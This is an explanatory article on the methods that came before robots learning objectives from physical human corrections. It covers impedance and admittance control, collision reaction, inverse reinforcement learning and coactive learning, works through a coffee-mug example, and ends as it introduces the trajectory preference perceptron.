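# What Came Before Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Corrections

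## How did robot arms respond to a human push before they learned from it?

Physical human-robot interaction (pHRI) is direct contact in which a person pushes, pulls or guides a robot. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee over a table, and a person sitting there pushes the arm down because they want the mug lower. In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan proposed that the arm treat such a push as evidence about what the person wants. It would then change its objective during the task and carry the mug lower for the rest of the way.

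Engineers had worked for decades on robot arms that people could push before those arms learned from the pushes. The arms' controllers determined how far an arm yielded, how fast it moved and what it did after the person let go.

### The path of the mug

An arm of this kind follows a planned path over time, called a trajectory and written ξ. A trajectory is a sequence of waypoints, each of which is one position of the arm. For example, an arm might carry a mug along a path with five waypoints. The first and last are fixed because the mug has to leave one place and arrive at another, and the middle three are each 0.5 m above the table.

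A feature is a measurable property of the motion, such as height above the table. The sum of its values along the trajectory is the feature count, Φ(ξ). Every path has the same start and end, so we can count only the three middle waypoints. With the mug at 0.5 m at each one, the height count is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. A path that carried the mug at 0.4 m would have a height count of 1.2.

The objective is the score that the robot maximises, θ·Φ(ξ), where the weights θ set how much each feature matters. If height is the only feature and its weight is −1, the original path scores −1.5 and the path at 0.4 m scores −1.2, so the robot chooses the lower path. If the weight is 0, both paths score 0 and the robot has no reason to go lower. A realistic objective has several features, including the tilt of the cup, and the weights determine how much of one the robot gives up for another. In *Physical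 Interaction as Communication*, a longer treatment of the 2017 proposal, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) also subtract a penalty for the person's effort, since people would rather the arm did the job without their help.

Most of the older controllers have no such weights. A planner or an engineer supplies the trajectory beforehand, and the controller responds to anything that pushes the arm off it.

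### Impedance control

A conventional position controller measures how far the arm is from its planned position and drives the motors hard to close the gap. This works well in free space, but Abu-Dakka and Saveriano consider it unsuitable for contact, especially with people, because the impact forces can be high (*Variable Impedance Control and Learning*, 2020).

Contact can also make a stable controller unstable. Hogan and Buerger (2005) show this in *Impedance and Interaction Control* with a robot of mass m and friction b. Its controller has a proportional gain K_P and an integral gain K_I, which builds up force for as long as an error lasts. The robot on its own is stable if K_I is below bK_P/m. When it grips an object of mass m_e, the limit drops to bK_P/(m + m_e). With m = 10 kg, b = 10 N·s/m and K_P = 100 N/m, the limit is 100 for the empty gripper and 50 once it holds a 10 kg object,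 so a robot with an integral gain of 80 would become unstable when it picked up that object.

In 1984 and 1985, Neville Hogan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that a controller should instead set the arm's mechanical impedance, the relation between a motion imposed on the arm and the force it returns. Force and motion at a point of contact both depend on what the arm is touching, so a controller cannot dictate either one without a full model of the surroundings. Impedance depends only on the robot, as Hogan and Buerger stress, so an engineer can specify it without knowing who or what will touch the arm.

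Impedance control makes the arm act like a spring, damper and mass attached to its planned trajectory:

M(ẍ − ẍ_r) + B(ẋ − ẋ_r) + K(x − x_r) = F

Here x is the arm's actual position, x_r is its planned position at that moment, and F is the force from the person. One dot stands for velocity and two for acceleration. The stiffness K resists deviation from the planned position, the damping B from the planned velocity, and the mass M from the planned acceleration.

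Suppose the mug arm has K = 200 N/m, B = 40 N·s/m and M = 2 kg, and a person pushes down with a steady 20 N, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. Once the arm settles, the spring balances the whole push, so the mug is 20/200 = 0.1 m below its planned path, at a height of 0.4 m. When the person lets go, the arm returns as quickly as it can with these values without overshooting. The remaining gap after t seconds is 0.1(1 + 10t)e^(−10t) metres, which is about 4 mm after half a second. To keep the mug low all the way across, the person has to keep pushing the whole time.

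To produce this behaviour, the controller reads the joint positions, calculates the forces of the imaginary spring and damper, and commands the motors to supply them. It doesn't need a force sensor if the arm is backdrivable, meaning that a hand can move it against its gears. The mass is harder to alter, and Sharifi, Zakerimanesh and colleagues explain in *Impedance Variation and Learning Strategies in Human-Robot Interaction* that a controller avoids force feedback by setting the target mass equal to the robot's real mass.

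Impedance control therefore suits light devices with little friction, such as the handles through which people feel a virtual object or steer a distant robot. High stiffness is harder to achieve because a high target impedance requires large control gains, which can make the control loop unstable (Schumacher, Wojtusch and colleagues, 2019, *An Introductory Review of Active Compliant Control*). Adding a force sensor helps to hide friction, but force feedback can make the robot unstable when it touches something. Hogan and Buerger model a slightly flexible robot with force feedback as two 10 kg masses joined by a spring. The model is stable in free air, but it oscillates more and more widely when it touches a second spring of ordinary stiffness.

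### Admittance control

Admittance control measures the applied force and computes the motion the arm should make, which an ordinary motion controller then carries out. Impedance control does the reverse, measuring a motion and applying a force in response. Both can use the same target equation, and if both worked perfectly, a person could not tell by touch which one was running.

In practice, engineers often leave the spring out. With K set to zero, B kept at 40 N·s/m and x_r held still, the steady 20 N push moves the arm at 20/40 = 0.5 m/s for as long as it lasts. On release, the virtual mass of 2 kg coasts for another 2.5 cm, and the arm stays where it stops because no spring pulls it back. A 0.2 s push lowers the mug by 10 cm, including the coasting.

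Hand guiding, in which an operator leads the arm through a movement, works this way. Sharifi and colleagues describe a welder who guides a robot-held torch along a seam. Nobody has specified the path in advance, so a spring would have nothing to pull the torch toward. Heavy damping steadies the torch during the slow weld, and light damping lets the welder swing it to the next seam. In this mode, the mug arm would hold its new height but have no plan for reaching the other side of the table, so the person would have to take it there.

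*Admittance control for physical human–robot interaction* (Keemink, van der Kooij and Stienen, 2018) reports that admittance control is used mostly in large, high-friction machines whose gears a person could not turn by hand, such as industrial arms and wearable exoskeletons. The motion controller, which is standard on industrial robots, overcomes the friction. Admittance control has also been used in flight simulators, a trainer for dental students and a device that helps patients relearn to walk.

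Admittance control and impedance control have opposite stability limits. Admittance control can easily render a stiff virtual wall but has difficulty making an arm feel light. A 20 N push requires an acceleration of 10 m/s² if the virtual mass is 2 kg, and 40 m/s² if it is 0.5 kg. If the person's arm is tense, a small movement of the robot produces a large opposing force. The motors always lag a little behind the command, so the robot reverses too late, and it and the person's arm begin to shake against each other. Keemink and colleagues report the same instability against stiff surfaces and treat reducing apparent mass as the central design problem.

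### Stopping, going limp and retiming

Both methods assume that the person means to touch the robot, but people also get in the way by accident. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues compared possible responses to such accidents in *Collision Detection and Reaction* (2008). They used a lightweight arm from the German Aerospace Center that weighs 14 kg and has seven joints, each with a torque sensor. Its controller subtracts the torques predicted by a model of the arm from the measured torques and attributes the difference to contact. In the basic version, a difference above 10% of a joint's maximum torque counts as a collision.

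The arm can then freeze where it detected the contact. It can go limp, with the motors supporting only its own weight, and torque feedback can make it feel even lighter. It can also back away, using an admittance controller that moves it in the direction of the push.

Haddadin and colleagues added a gentler response, which changes the arm's timing but keeps it on its planned path. Normally the controller moves along the trajectory by a fixed time step. A push against the direction of travel shortens the step, a harder push reduces it to zero, and an even harder one makes it negative, so the arm moves back along the path. The controller treats moderate pushes as intended contact and retimes the motion, but it treats a very large force as a collision and makes the arm go limp. If the person steps aside after a moderate push, the arm carries on. Under this scheme, a person could stop the arm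 carrying the mug or send it back, but could not push it lower, because it stays on its original path.

To measure the protection, Haddadin and colleagues ran the arm into a person's chest at 0.7 m/s. The person stood relaxed, with nothing behind them to pin their body, and could not see the robot coming. The arm either ignored the impact, stopped or went limp. Detection took about 14 milliseconds. When the arm stopped or went limp, the contact force stayed below about 75 N and fell to zero in less than 100 milliseconds. The team judged that if the arm ignored the impact, the force would exceed the 150 N proposed in ISO 10218, a safety standard for industrial robots, but stay far below the 1,150 N or more that a chest can tolerate.

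The benefit depends on which part of the body the robot hits. A chest is heavy and gives way slowly, which leaves the robot time to react. When the robot struck an outstretched human arm at 1.5 m/s, reacting did not reduce the first peak of force, and a hard blow to the head lasts only 4 to 10 milliseconds. Human subjects also varied too much for the team to rank the limp responses, so it built a test rig from a spring and a sliding mass. All these measurements concern the force on a body, and nobody in the trials was trying to change how the robot did its job.

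### Shared control and adaptive stiffness

No fixed stiffness and damping suits every contact, because an arm should be firm for slow, precise work and loose for long, quick movements. Abu-Dakka and Saveriano date variable impedance control to 1995, when Ikeura and Inooka proposed it for robots that help people lift things. One later rule reduces the damping when the person pushes in the direction of travel and raises it when the person pushes against it. Suppose the damping starts at 40 N·s/m and changes by 1 N·s/m for each newton of force. A 20 N push along the motion then halves the damping, which doubles the arm's steady speed from 0.5 to 1 m/s. The same push against the motion raises the damping to 60 N·s/m, and the arm brakes.

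Changing the stiffness is riskier because a stretched spring stores energy. At 200 N/m and 10 cm, the imaginary spring holds 1 joule. If the controller doubles the stiffness while the hand is still holding the arm down, the spring holds 2 joules, and the arm comes back with energy that the person never put in. Sharifi and colleagues describe a remedy in which the controller counts the energy lost in the damper as stored in a virtual tank, and adds variable stiffness only while the tank isn't empty.

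Shared control also adjusts who leads. In *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012) assign each partner a cost made up of error and effort, and define a role by whose error and whose effort the partner tries to reduce. An assistant tries to reduce the leader's error. A teacher tries to reduce the student's error while saving effort, and so helps no more than necessary. They simulated two people moving a single mass over 2 m. In the assistance case, the helper's total squared force was 2.7 times the leader's. A teacher spent 0.75 times as much effort as a hard-working student and 3.59 times as much as a lazy one, although the teacher's own cost was the same in both cases. These simulations show how a change in one partner's behaviour can change how effort is divided without any explicit command.

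Some controllers also estimated what the person was about to do. Duchaine and Gosselin, whose work Abu-Dakka and Saveriano review, inferred the person's intention from how quickly the applied force changed, and adjusted the damping to suit it. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control for Haptic Assistance*, by Medina, Lee and Hirche, varied how active the robot was according to its confidence in predicting the person's behaviour.

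Li, Tee and colleagues (2016), in *A framework of human–robot coordination based on game theory and policy iteration*, came closest to the later idea, at least in their vocabulary. They estimated the person's control objective from the measured force and used it to adapt the robot's objective. But the robot's objective consisted of the error from a predefined trajectory, the person's effort and the robot's effort, and they adapted only the balance between these terms. As Losey and colleagues describe it, the arm becomes less stiff when the person exerts more force. If a firm push made the mug arm halve its stiffness to 100 N/m, the same 20 N would lower the mug by 20 cm instead of 10, but the spring would still pull it towards 0.5 m.

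### Was the push only a disturbance?

Losey and colleagues begin their paper by claiming that state-of-the-art methods treat physical interactions as disturbances for the robot to "reject or avoid". An article on the robotics website Robohub makes the same argument with an everyday example, saying that a robot spilling a drink will keep spilling it once the person correcting it lets go.

The claim that robot arms treated a human push as a disturbance to reject is fair for stiff position control but wrong for the tradition as a whole. At a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, the 20 N push would move the mug by only one millimetre. However, Hogan and Buerger consider the disturbance-rejection approach and conclude that it "does not seem promising". Contact forces can exceed what the robot can produce, and they depend on what the robot does, whereas the standard theory assumes disturbances that do not.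 Hogan instead shaped how the arm responds to the disturbance. In hand guiding, the force is a command, and the arm has no other source of instructions. Haddadin and colleagues call their contact estimator a "disturbance observer", but they use its output to distinguish deliberate pushes from accidental ones. There was also enough research on human intent for a survey, *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (Losey, McDonald and colleagues, 2018). Losey and O'Malley worked on both this survey and the 2017 proposal.

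Measuring a force does not show what the force means. *Human-Inspired Force-Motion Imitation Learning with Dynamic Response for Adaptive Robotic Manipulation*, a research framework from December 2025, estimates contact force from the arm's momentum, on the same principle as the 2008 observer. It uses the estimate to record human demonstrations. Commercial arms with torque sensors in their joints, such as Franka Emika's Panda and KUKA's iiwa, were on sale by 2019, so the force signal is widely available.

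In the body of their paper, Losey and colleagues make a narrower and much better supported claim. They distinguish arms that ignore the push, arms that go passive and arms that comply, and object that in each case the robot afterwards resumes its planned trajectory. That description fits every case except hand guiding without a spring, where the arm resumes nothing, though the push still has no lasting effect on an objective. Even the extension that Haddadin and colleagues planned, an arm that would bend its path around a contact, was meant to return to the original trajectory afterwards.

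Most of these controllers kept the task objective fixed. They could make the arm soft or quick to stop, and some could estimate how much help the person needed, but none of that changed the weight on height. After the push, the mug's planned path still has a height count of 1.5, and the arm will carry the next mug across the table at 0.5 m.

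## How did robots learn an objective from demonstrations, and why did arms make this hard?

To change its weight on height, a robot must first work out what the weight should be. By 2017, roboticists could do this with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the objective that would explain observed behaviour. That behaviour is usually a demonstration, a complete example of the task performed by a person. The algorithm assumes that the demonstration is optimal or nearly so.

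In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use driving to explain why a robot needs to learn its objective from demonstrations. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the curb and choice of lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could write down how much weight to give each factor. Engineers usually adjusted such weights by hand until the robot behaved well. Copying the driver's path wouldn't work, because the traffic is different each time. A robot that knows the weights can plan a new path.

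### Many objectives explain the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the problem as extracting a reward function, or objective, from observed, optimal behaviour. They pointed out that many objectives can make the same behaviour optimal, a basic difficulty they called degeneracy.

Suppose the planner for the mug arm has only two paths to choose from, one at 0.5 m with a height count of 1.5 and one at 0.2 m with a height count of 0.6. A person demonstrates the lower path. Height weights of −1, −10 and −0.01 all explain this choice. A weight of 0 explains it too, because the two paths then tie for best. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) point out in *Maximum Margin Planning* that every possible behaviour is optimal under an objective that is zero everywhere, so more demonstrations can't rule that objective out.

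Ambiguity matters most when the surroundings change. If a lamp hangs over the table, the lower path also keeps the mug away from the lamp. The demonstration could come from a person who wants the mug low or from one who only wants to protect the lamp. Without the lamp, a robot should act differently for these two people.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose an objective that separates the observed behaviour as much as possible from the alternatives. This picks one objective, but the person may have had a different one in mind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the objective. They offer a resolution for problems with entropy regularisation, in which the agent's choices are partly random and better choices are more likely. Randomness helps because the frequency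 of a choice then indicates how strong the preference is. Someone who takes the lower path 99% of the time has a stronger preference for it than someone who takes it 60% of the time, but if both always took it, their choices would not show whose preference was stronger.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to match the expert's score without knowing the true weights. If the robot's average feature counts equal the expert's, the two get the same score under any weights. Their algorithm keeps a list of behaviours, starting with an arbitrary one. At each step, it looks for the weights under which the expert beats every behaviour on the list by the largest margin, then adds the best behaviour for those weights to the list. It stops when that margin is below a small number ε. At least one behaviour on the list then scores within ε of the expert under the expert's true objective,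 although the algorithm may never find that objective.

But different paths can have the same feature counts. A mug carried at heights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m has a height count of 0.6, the same as a mug carried at 0.2 m at all three points. Matching the count therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer the steady path. The two methods that later work on corrections used most each had a rule for choosing among such paths.

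### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff and colleagues required the demonstration to beat every other path by a margin, which is larger for paths that differ more from the demonstration:

θ·Φ(ξ_D) ≥ θ·Φ(ξ) + L(ξ)

Here ξ_D is the demonstration and L(ξ) measures how far another path departs from it, for example by counting the waypoints that differ. The path at 0.5 m differs from the demonstration at all three middle waypoints, so L is 3. The condition becomes 0.6θ ≥ 1.5θ + 3, so θ must be −3.33 or lower, which rules out a weight of 0. The method selects the passing weight that is smallest in magnitude, −3.33.

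A real planner has far too many paths to check one at a time. The algorithm therefore adds L(ξ) to each path's score as a bonus and asks the planner for the best path, ξ*. This is the path that most threatens the demonstration's lead. The algorithm then updates the weights:

θ ← θ + η(Φ(ξ_D) − Φ(ξ*))

The step size η sets how far the weights move, and the full rule also shrinks them slightly towards zero at each update. If the height weight starts at 0, the bonus of 3 makes the planner favour the path at 0.5 m. The height weight then changes by η(0.6 − 1.5), or −0.9η. This update moves the weights towards the demonstration's feature counts and away from those of the planner's path.

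With η = 1 and no shrinking, the weight is −0.9 after one step. The demonstration then has the better score, but by less than 3. After four steps the weight is −3.6, the demonstration has the better score even with the bonus counted against it, and the updates stop.

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on route planning for outdoor robots. They trained the planner on a single example route on a satellite image, then had it plan a route in another region. The planner kept to roads if the example followed a road, and to trees if the example stayed among trees. In a second test, which used laser measurements taken from a helicopter, they compared the method with a classifier that predicted each next move directly. The classifier usually got 70% to 85% of moves right, but its routes were poor. Even at 85%, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is only about 20% if the errors are independent.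 A planner avoids this problem because it scores the route as a whole.

### Maximum entropy IRL

People don't always demonstrate the same thing. If someone carries the mug at 0.2 m one day and at 0.5 m the next, no weight can make each path beat the other by 3. Maximum margin planning permits violations at a price, but Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still considered this a significant drawback, since imperfect demonstrations are common. They replaced the margin with a probability for each path:

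P(ξ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal scores are equally likely, and each extra point of score makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. At a height weight of −1, the lower mug path has a probability of 71% and the higher one 29%. Of the many distributions that match the demonstrations' average feature counts, this one has the greatest entropy, so it adds no preference between paths beyond what the counts require. The 2017 proposal later used the same exponential form to interpret pushes.

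To learn the weights, the algorithm makes the demonstrations as probable as it can. Each step is

θ ← θ + η(Φ_D − E[Φ])

where Φ_D is the average feature count of the demonstrations and E[Φ] is the average that the model expects under its current weights. Starting from a weight of 0, the model gives each mug path a probability of one half and expects a height count of 1.05, so the weight moves by −0.45η. If the current weights put nearly all the probability on the path at 0.5 m, the expected count is about 1.5 and the weight moves by −0.9η. That is the same step as in maximum margin planning. The only difference in the update is what the algorithm subtracts: maximum margin planning uses the counts of one rival path, and maximum entropy IRL uses an average over all of them.

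The method tolerates noise because it uses the average over demonstrations. Suppose a person gives ten demonstrations, eight at 0.2 m and two at 0.5 m. Their average count is 0.78. Learning settles at a weight of about −1.54, where the model gives the lower path a probability of 80%. The two higher demonstrations weaken the inferred preference for the lower path but don't reverse it. If all ten were at 0.2 m, the weight would keep falling without limit, which is one reason to penalise large weights.

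Ziebart and colleagues tried this on taxi routes. They collected location data from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. After discarding short, looping and noisy trips, they trained on 20% of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403. Given only a trip's start and destination, the model predicted a most likely route that overlapped with the driver's for 79% of the distance on average. The overlap was 75% for maximum margin planning and 72% for choosing the fastest route. The model matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of the trips, against 47% for maximum margin planning. The gains were modest but statistically significant, and the setting suited the method because it had many drivers who don't all choose alike. By 2022, a successor called maximum causal entropy IRL was the most popular form of IRL, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy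 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

### From roads to arms

Ziebart and colleagues' road network had more than 300,000 segments, but an arm moves in a much larger space. If each of seven joints could take only 100 positions, the arm would have 100 trillion configurations, not counting the paths between them. An algorithm can't find the exact best path in such a space or compute Z(θ) by summing over all paths.

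In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013), Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues dealt with this by requiring only that a demonstration be locally optimal, meaning better than the paths close to it. Their algorithm also favours objectives that use few features. They used it to learn how an arm should position its spare joints and to learn objectives for grasping and manipulation. It outperformed earlier algorithms on high-dimensional problems.

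Demonstrations for a robot arm often come from kinesthetic teaching, in which a person takes hold of the limp arm and guides it through the task. Losey and colleagues cite Kalakrishnan and colleagues' work as an example. In the University of Washington's *Graph Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, a person moves the robot to show it how to carry a cup of water without spilling, and the robot then plans its own path in a new scene. Kinesthetic teaching needs no cameras or remote controls. It also avoids translating a human arm's movements into a robot's, because the person moves the robot's own joints and can only show movements the robot can make.

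Guiding the arm well is harder. Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues (2015), in *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control*, call it awkward and say it produces jerky, inexact motions. Part of the trouble is the number of joints. Six numbers fix the hand's position and orientation, so an arm with seven joints has one to spare, and its elbow can swing while the mug stays still. A person watching the mug may ignore the elbow. If the person guides only the hand, software has to fill in the remaining joint angles, and the resulting motion isn't optimal either.

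An IRL algorithm cannot distinguish the deliberate parts of a motion from the accidental ones. Suppose elbow height is also a feature, and the person happens to hold the elbow 0.1 m above the robot's usual path at each of the three waypoints. The demonstration's elbow count is then 0.3 higher than the robot's. The same update that lowers the weight on mug height by 0.9η raises the weight on elbow height by 0.3η, even though the person doesn't care where the elbow goes.

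### How well do people give demonstrations?

In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012), 34 students with no experience of robotics or machine learning taught skills to Simon, a humanoid robot with seven joints in each arm, by moving its right arm. Some skills had a definite goal, such as stacking a block or closing a box, and others were gestures, such as a salute. The robot recorded either the whole movement or only keyframes. Keyframes were single arm positions that the student saved with a spoken command, and the robot filled in the movement between them. Each student used both methods, and the researchers varied the order.

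Twenty-two of the 34 participants went on to two further conditions, first editing their own keyframes and then editing a ready-made skill that was slightly wrong, such as a touch that missed by a few centimetres. The results for skills with a definite goal were as follows.

| Teaching method | Students | Success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 34 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
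| Keyframes | 34 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Editing their own keyframes | 22 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Editing a flawed skill | 22 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

Whole-trajectory demonstrations were also quicker, averaging 19 seconds against 34 for keyframes. But students practised more for them, with only 4 minimal practice sessions compared with 17 for keyframes. With keyframes, students often forgot to save the positions needed to move the arm around an obstacle, and only noticed when the robot hit it.

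Two animation experts rated gestures taught with keyframes higher than those taught with whole trajectories. On a seven-point scale for closeness to perfection, their median ratings were 6 and 5 for keyframes and 5 and 4 for whole trajectories. Akgun and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of moving a seven-joint arm smoothly. The students themselves rated the two methods about equally.

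Repairing a flawed skill had the highest success rate, at 64%. That condition always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Of the 22 students, 12 said the flawed starting point made teaching easier and 5 said it made teaching harder. The robot in this study learned to reproduce movements with a statistical model and did not infer an objective, so the results measure how well people demonstrate. An IRL algorithm might have done better or worse with the same recordings.

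Noise-tolerant methods don't need smooth or exact demonstrations if people give enough of them for random errors to cancel. For example, if the elbow is 0.1 m too high in one demonstration and 0.1 m too low in the next, the two errors cancel in the average count. But in Akgun and colleagues' study, people often gave only one demonstration. Averaging also works less well for errors that repeat. If holding the elbow high is the easiest way to move the arm, the elbow will be high in every demonstration, and the error will remain in the average. Doerr and colleagues observe that earlier work on complex robots generally took care to use demonstrations that were good enough. Their own method accepts partial ones, such as a final grasp without the movement leading up to it.

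### Learning after the task

Even a perfect demonstration can improve only the robot's later attempts, because the algorithm updates the weights after the demonstration ends. To teach the arm carrying the mug, a person has to take over and guide it all the way across the table, so the coffee is delivered before the robot learns from the demonstration. The person has to demonstrate the entire path even if the robot's own path was wrong only in its height.

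Ratliff and colleagues made some progress on this with an online version of maximum margin planning. The robot plans a path, is shown the correct path or corrections to its own, and updates its weights before the next problem. If some set of weights satisfies every margin, the total error over n problems grows no faster than a constant times √(n(1 + ln n)), so the average error shrinks towards zero.

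That guarantee assumes that the person supplies the right path. Suppose the person wants the mug at 0.2 m but lowers it only from 0.5 to 0.4 m. The algorithm looks for a weight that makes 0.4 m better than both 0.5 m and 0.2 m. No such weight exists when height is the only feature, because a negative weight favours 0.2 m and a positive weight favours 0.5 m.

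## How does coactive learning use small improvements, and how well did it work on robot arms?

Coactive learning is a form of online learning in which the user answers each proposal with a somewhat better one. When a person lowers the mug only part of the way, from 0.5 to 0.4 m, a coactive algorithm treats this as evidence that 0.4 m is better than 0.5 m, but not that 0.4 m is the best height.

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proposed the model mainly for search engines and recommendation services, but conjectured that it would also suit personal robots.

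### Proposals, replies and regret

In each round, the system receives a context, such as a search query or the layout of a table. It proposes something, such as a ranking of web pages or a path for the mug, and the user replies with an improved version. The user's utility for a proposal is its score under their true objective, θ*·Φ. The system never observes this score and learns only that the reply is supposed to be better than the proposal.

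In *Coactive Learning*, the journal version, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) describe this as cooperation between a user who has preferences but cannot search through every possible ranking or path and a system that can search but does not know those preferences.

Regret is how much worse the system's proposals score than the best possible ones under the user's true objective. Suppose the true weight on height is −1 and the arm can carry the mug no lower than 0.2 m. The proposal at 0.5 m scores −1.5 and the best path scores −0.6, so the regret in that round is 0.9. The theory gives an upper bound on the average regret over T rounds.

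Feedback quality, α, is the fraction of the possible improvement that a correction achieves. Lowering the whole path to 0.4 m raises the score by 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so α is one third. An optimal correction has an α of 1.

People also make mistakes, so the model includes a slack term ε:

improvement ≥ α × regret − ε

Suppose α is one third and the person accidentally raises one waypoint from 0.5 to 0.6 m. The score falls by 0.1 when it should have risen by 0.3, so the slack is 0.4. The 2015 version also allows negative slack, so an unusually good correction can make up for a bad one. In a weaker version of the model, corrections only have to be good enough on average. The algorithm doesn't use α or ε, which appear only in the analysis.

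### The preference perceptron

Shivaswamy and Joachims' basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero. It proposes whatever scores highest under its current weights, then updates them:

θ ← θ + Φ(improved) − Φ(proposed)

This update resembles the one in maximum margin planning, but it uses a correction instead of a demonstration and has no margin. When the person lowers the mug from 0.5 to 0.4 m, the height count falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the weight moves from 0 to −0.3. Any negative weight favours the lowest path, so the next proposal is at 0.2 m, a height the person never showed the arm. One correction is enough here because there is only one feature. If the person also cares about tilt, the system has to learn how much height matters relative to tilt, which usually takes more corrections.

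The proof that regret shrinks has three steps. The first limits the length of the learned weight vector. Each update changes its squared length by

2θ·(Φ(improved) − Φ(proposed)) + ‖Φ(improved) − Φ(proposed)‖²

The first term is zero or negative, because the proposal had the highest score under the current weights. If R is the length of the longest feature vector, the second term is at most (2R)². After T rounds, the weight vector therefore has length at most 2R√T.

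The second step compares the learned weights θ with the true weights θ*. Each update raises θ*·θ by the improvement in the user's utility, so after T rounds θ*·θ equals the sum of the improvements. The dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2R√T‖θ*‖.

The third step uses the definition of α. Each improvement is at least α times that round's regret, minus the slack. Substituting this into the limit and dividing by αT gives

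average regret ≤ (1/αT)Σε + 2R‖θ*‖/(α√T)

With α = 0.5, R = ‖θ*‖ = 1 and no slack, the bound is 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.1 after 1,600. Regret in any round is at most 2, because scores lie between −1 and 1. Optimal replies would halve the bound but not change how fast it shrinks. Persistent slack is more damaging, because an average slack of 0.05 adds 0.1 to the bound however many rounds there are.

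### Are the replies really improvements?

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked their main assumption with data from an earlier study of web search. Sixteen undergraduates each used Google to answer ten questions. About a third of them saw the top ten results in reverse order, and another third saw the first two results swapped.

The researchers inferred improved rankings from the students' clicks. For each question, they took the first list of results and moved everything the student had clicked while working on that question to the top. Five assessors separately ranked the results by relevance, and the researchers used those rankings to score each list's quality, giving the top positions the most weight.

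The inferred ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The two scored the same for the remaining 30%, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The pattern held for the normal, swapped and reversed lists. This is good evidence that clicks can supply improvements, although the sample was small and the students were not correcting a robot. The model needs slack to allow for cases like the 10% where the inferred ranking was worse.

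### Faster bounds and the number of features

Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general. In their proof, every round involves a new feature, and the system must choose between more of it and less of it. The true weight always makes the other option better. Over 100 rounds there are 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, so ‖θ*‖ is 1. Every proposal is wrong and has a regret of 0.2, so the average regret is also 0.2, which equals the preference perceptron's bound for α = 1. The user gives the optimal reply every time, but the system can't learn anything about the next feature from it.

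Later researchers obtained faster rates by fixing the number of features, d. They studied nearly the same exchange under the name online inverse linear optimisation and usually report total regret, which can grow as √T for the preference perceptron. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gave an efficient algorithm whose total regret grows only as d ln T. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) matched this rate with a simpler update related to the perceptron.

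Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, showed how to keep the total within a multiple of d, however many rounds there are. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main proof. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, lowered the limit to a multiple of √d, and Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, achieved a limit of the same order in polynomial time.

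This is consistent with the 2012 result, whose construction uses as many features as rounds (d = T). A total regret of √d is therefore √T, and the average regret is again 1/√T. With only four features, the construction would run out of new features after four rounds.

Among the newer results, the d ln T bounds and Sakaue's √d bound assume that the user's replies are optimal. Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues require only that each reply be at least as good as the proposal, but they measure regret against the reply rather than the best option. If a user's corrections were always tiny, a system could do well by that measure while its proposals remained far from the best.

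If every reply achieves at least a fraction α of the possible improvement, regret against the best option is at most regret against the reply divided by α. Gupta and colleagues prove that total regret against the reply stays below 13√d for d features when the weight and feature vectors have length at most 1. With four features and α = 0.5, total regret against the best option is therefore below 52. After 100 rounds, this limits average regret to 0.52, a weaker guarantee than the preference perceptron's 0.4. After 1,600 rounds, the limit is about 0.03, much stronger than the perceptron's 0.1.

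Some replies are worse than the proposal. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) covers these with a bound of order √d + d^(1/4)√D, where D is the total amount by which the replies fall short of optimal. This bound is also relative to the replies. The earlier d ln T algorithms similarly tolerate suboptimal replies, with an extra term that grows as √D.

### Teaching a robot arm by correcting its path

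Jain, Joachims and colleagues (2013) applied coactive learning to robot arms in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*. Their algorithm, the trajectory preference perceptron, uses a standard planner to sample possible trajectories, then ranks them by their score under the current weights. This avoids searching every path a seven-joint arm could take.

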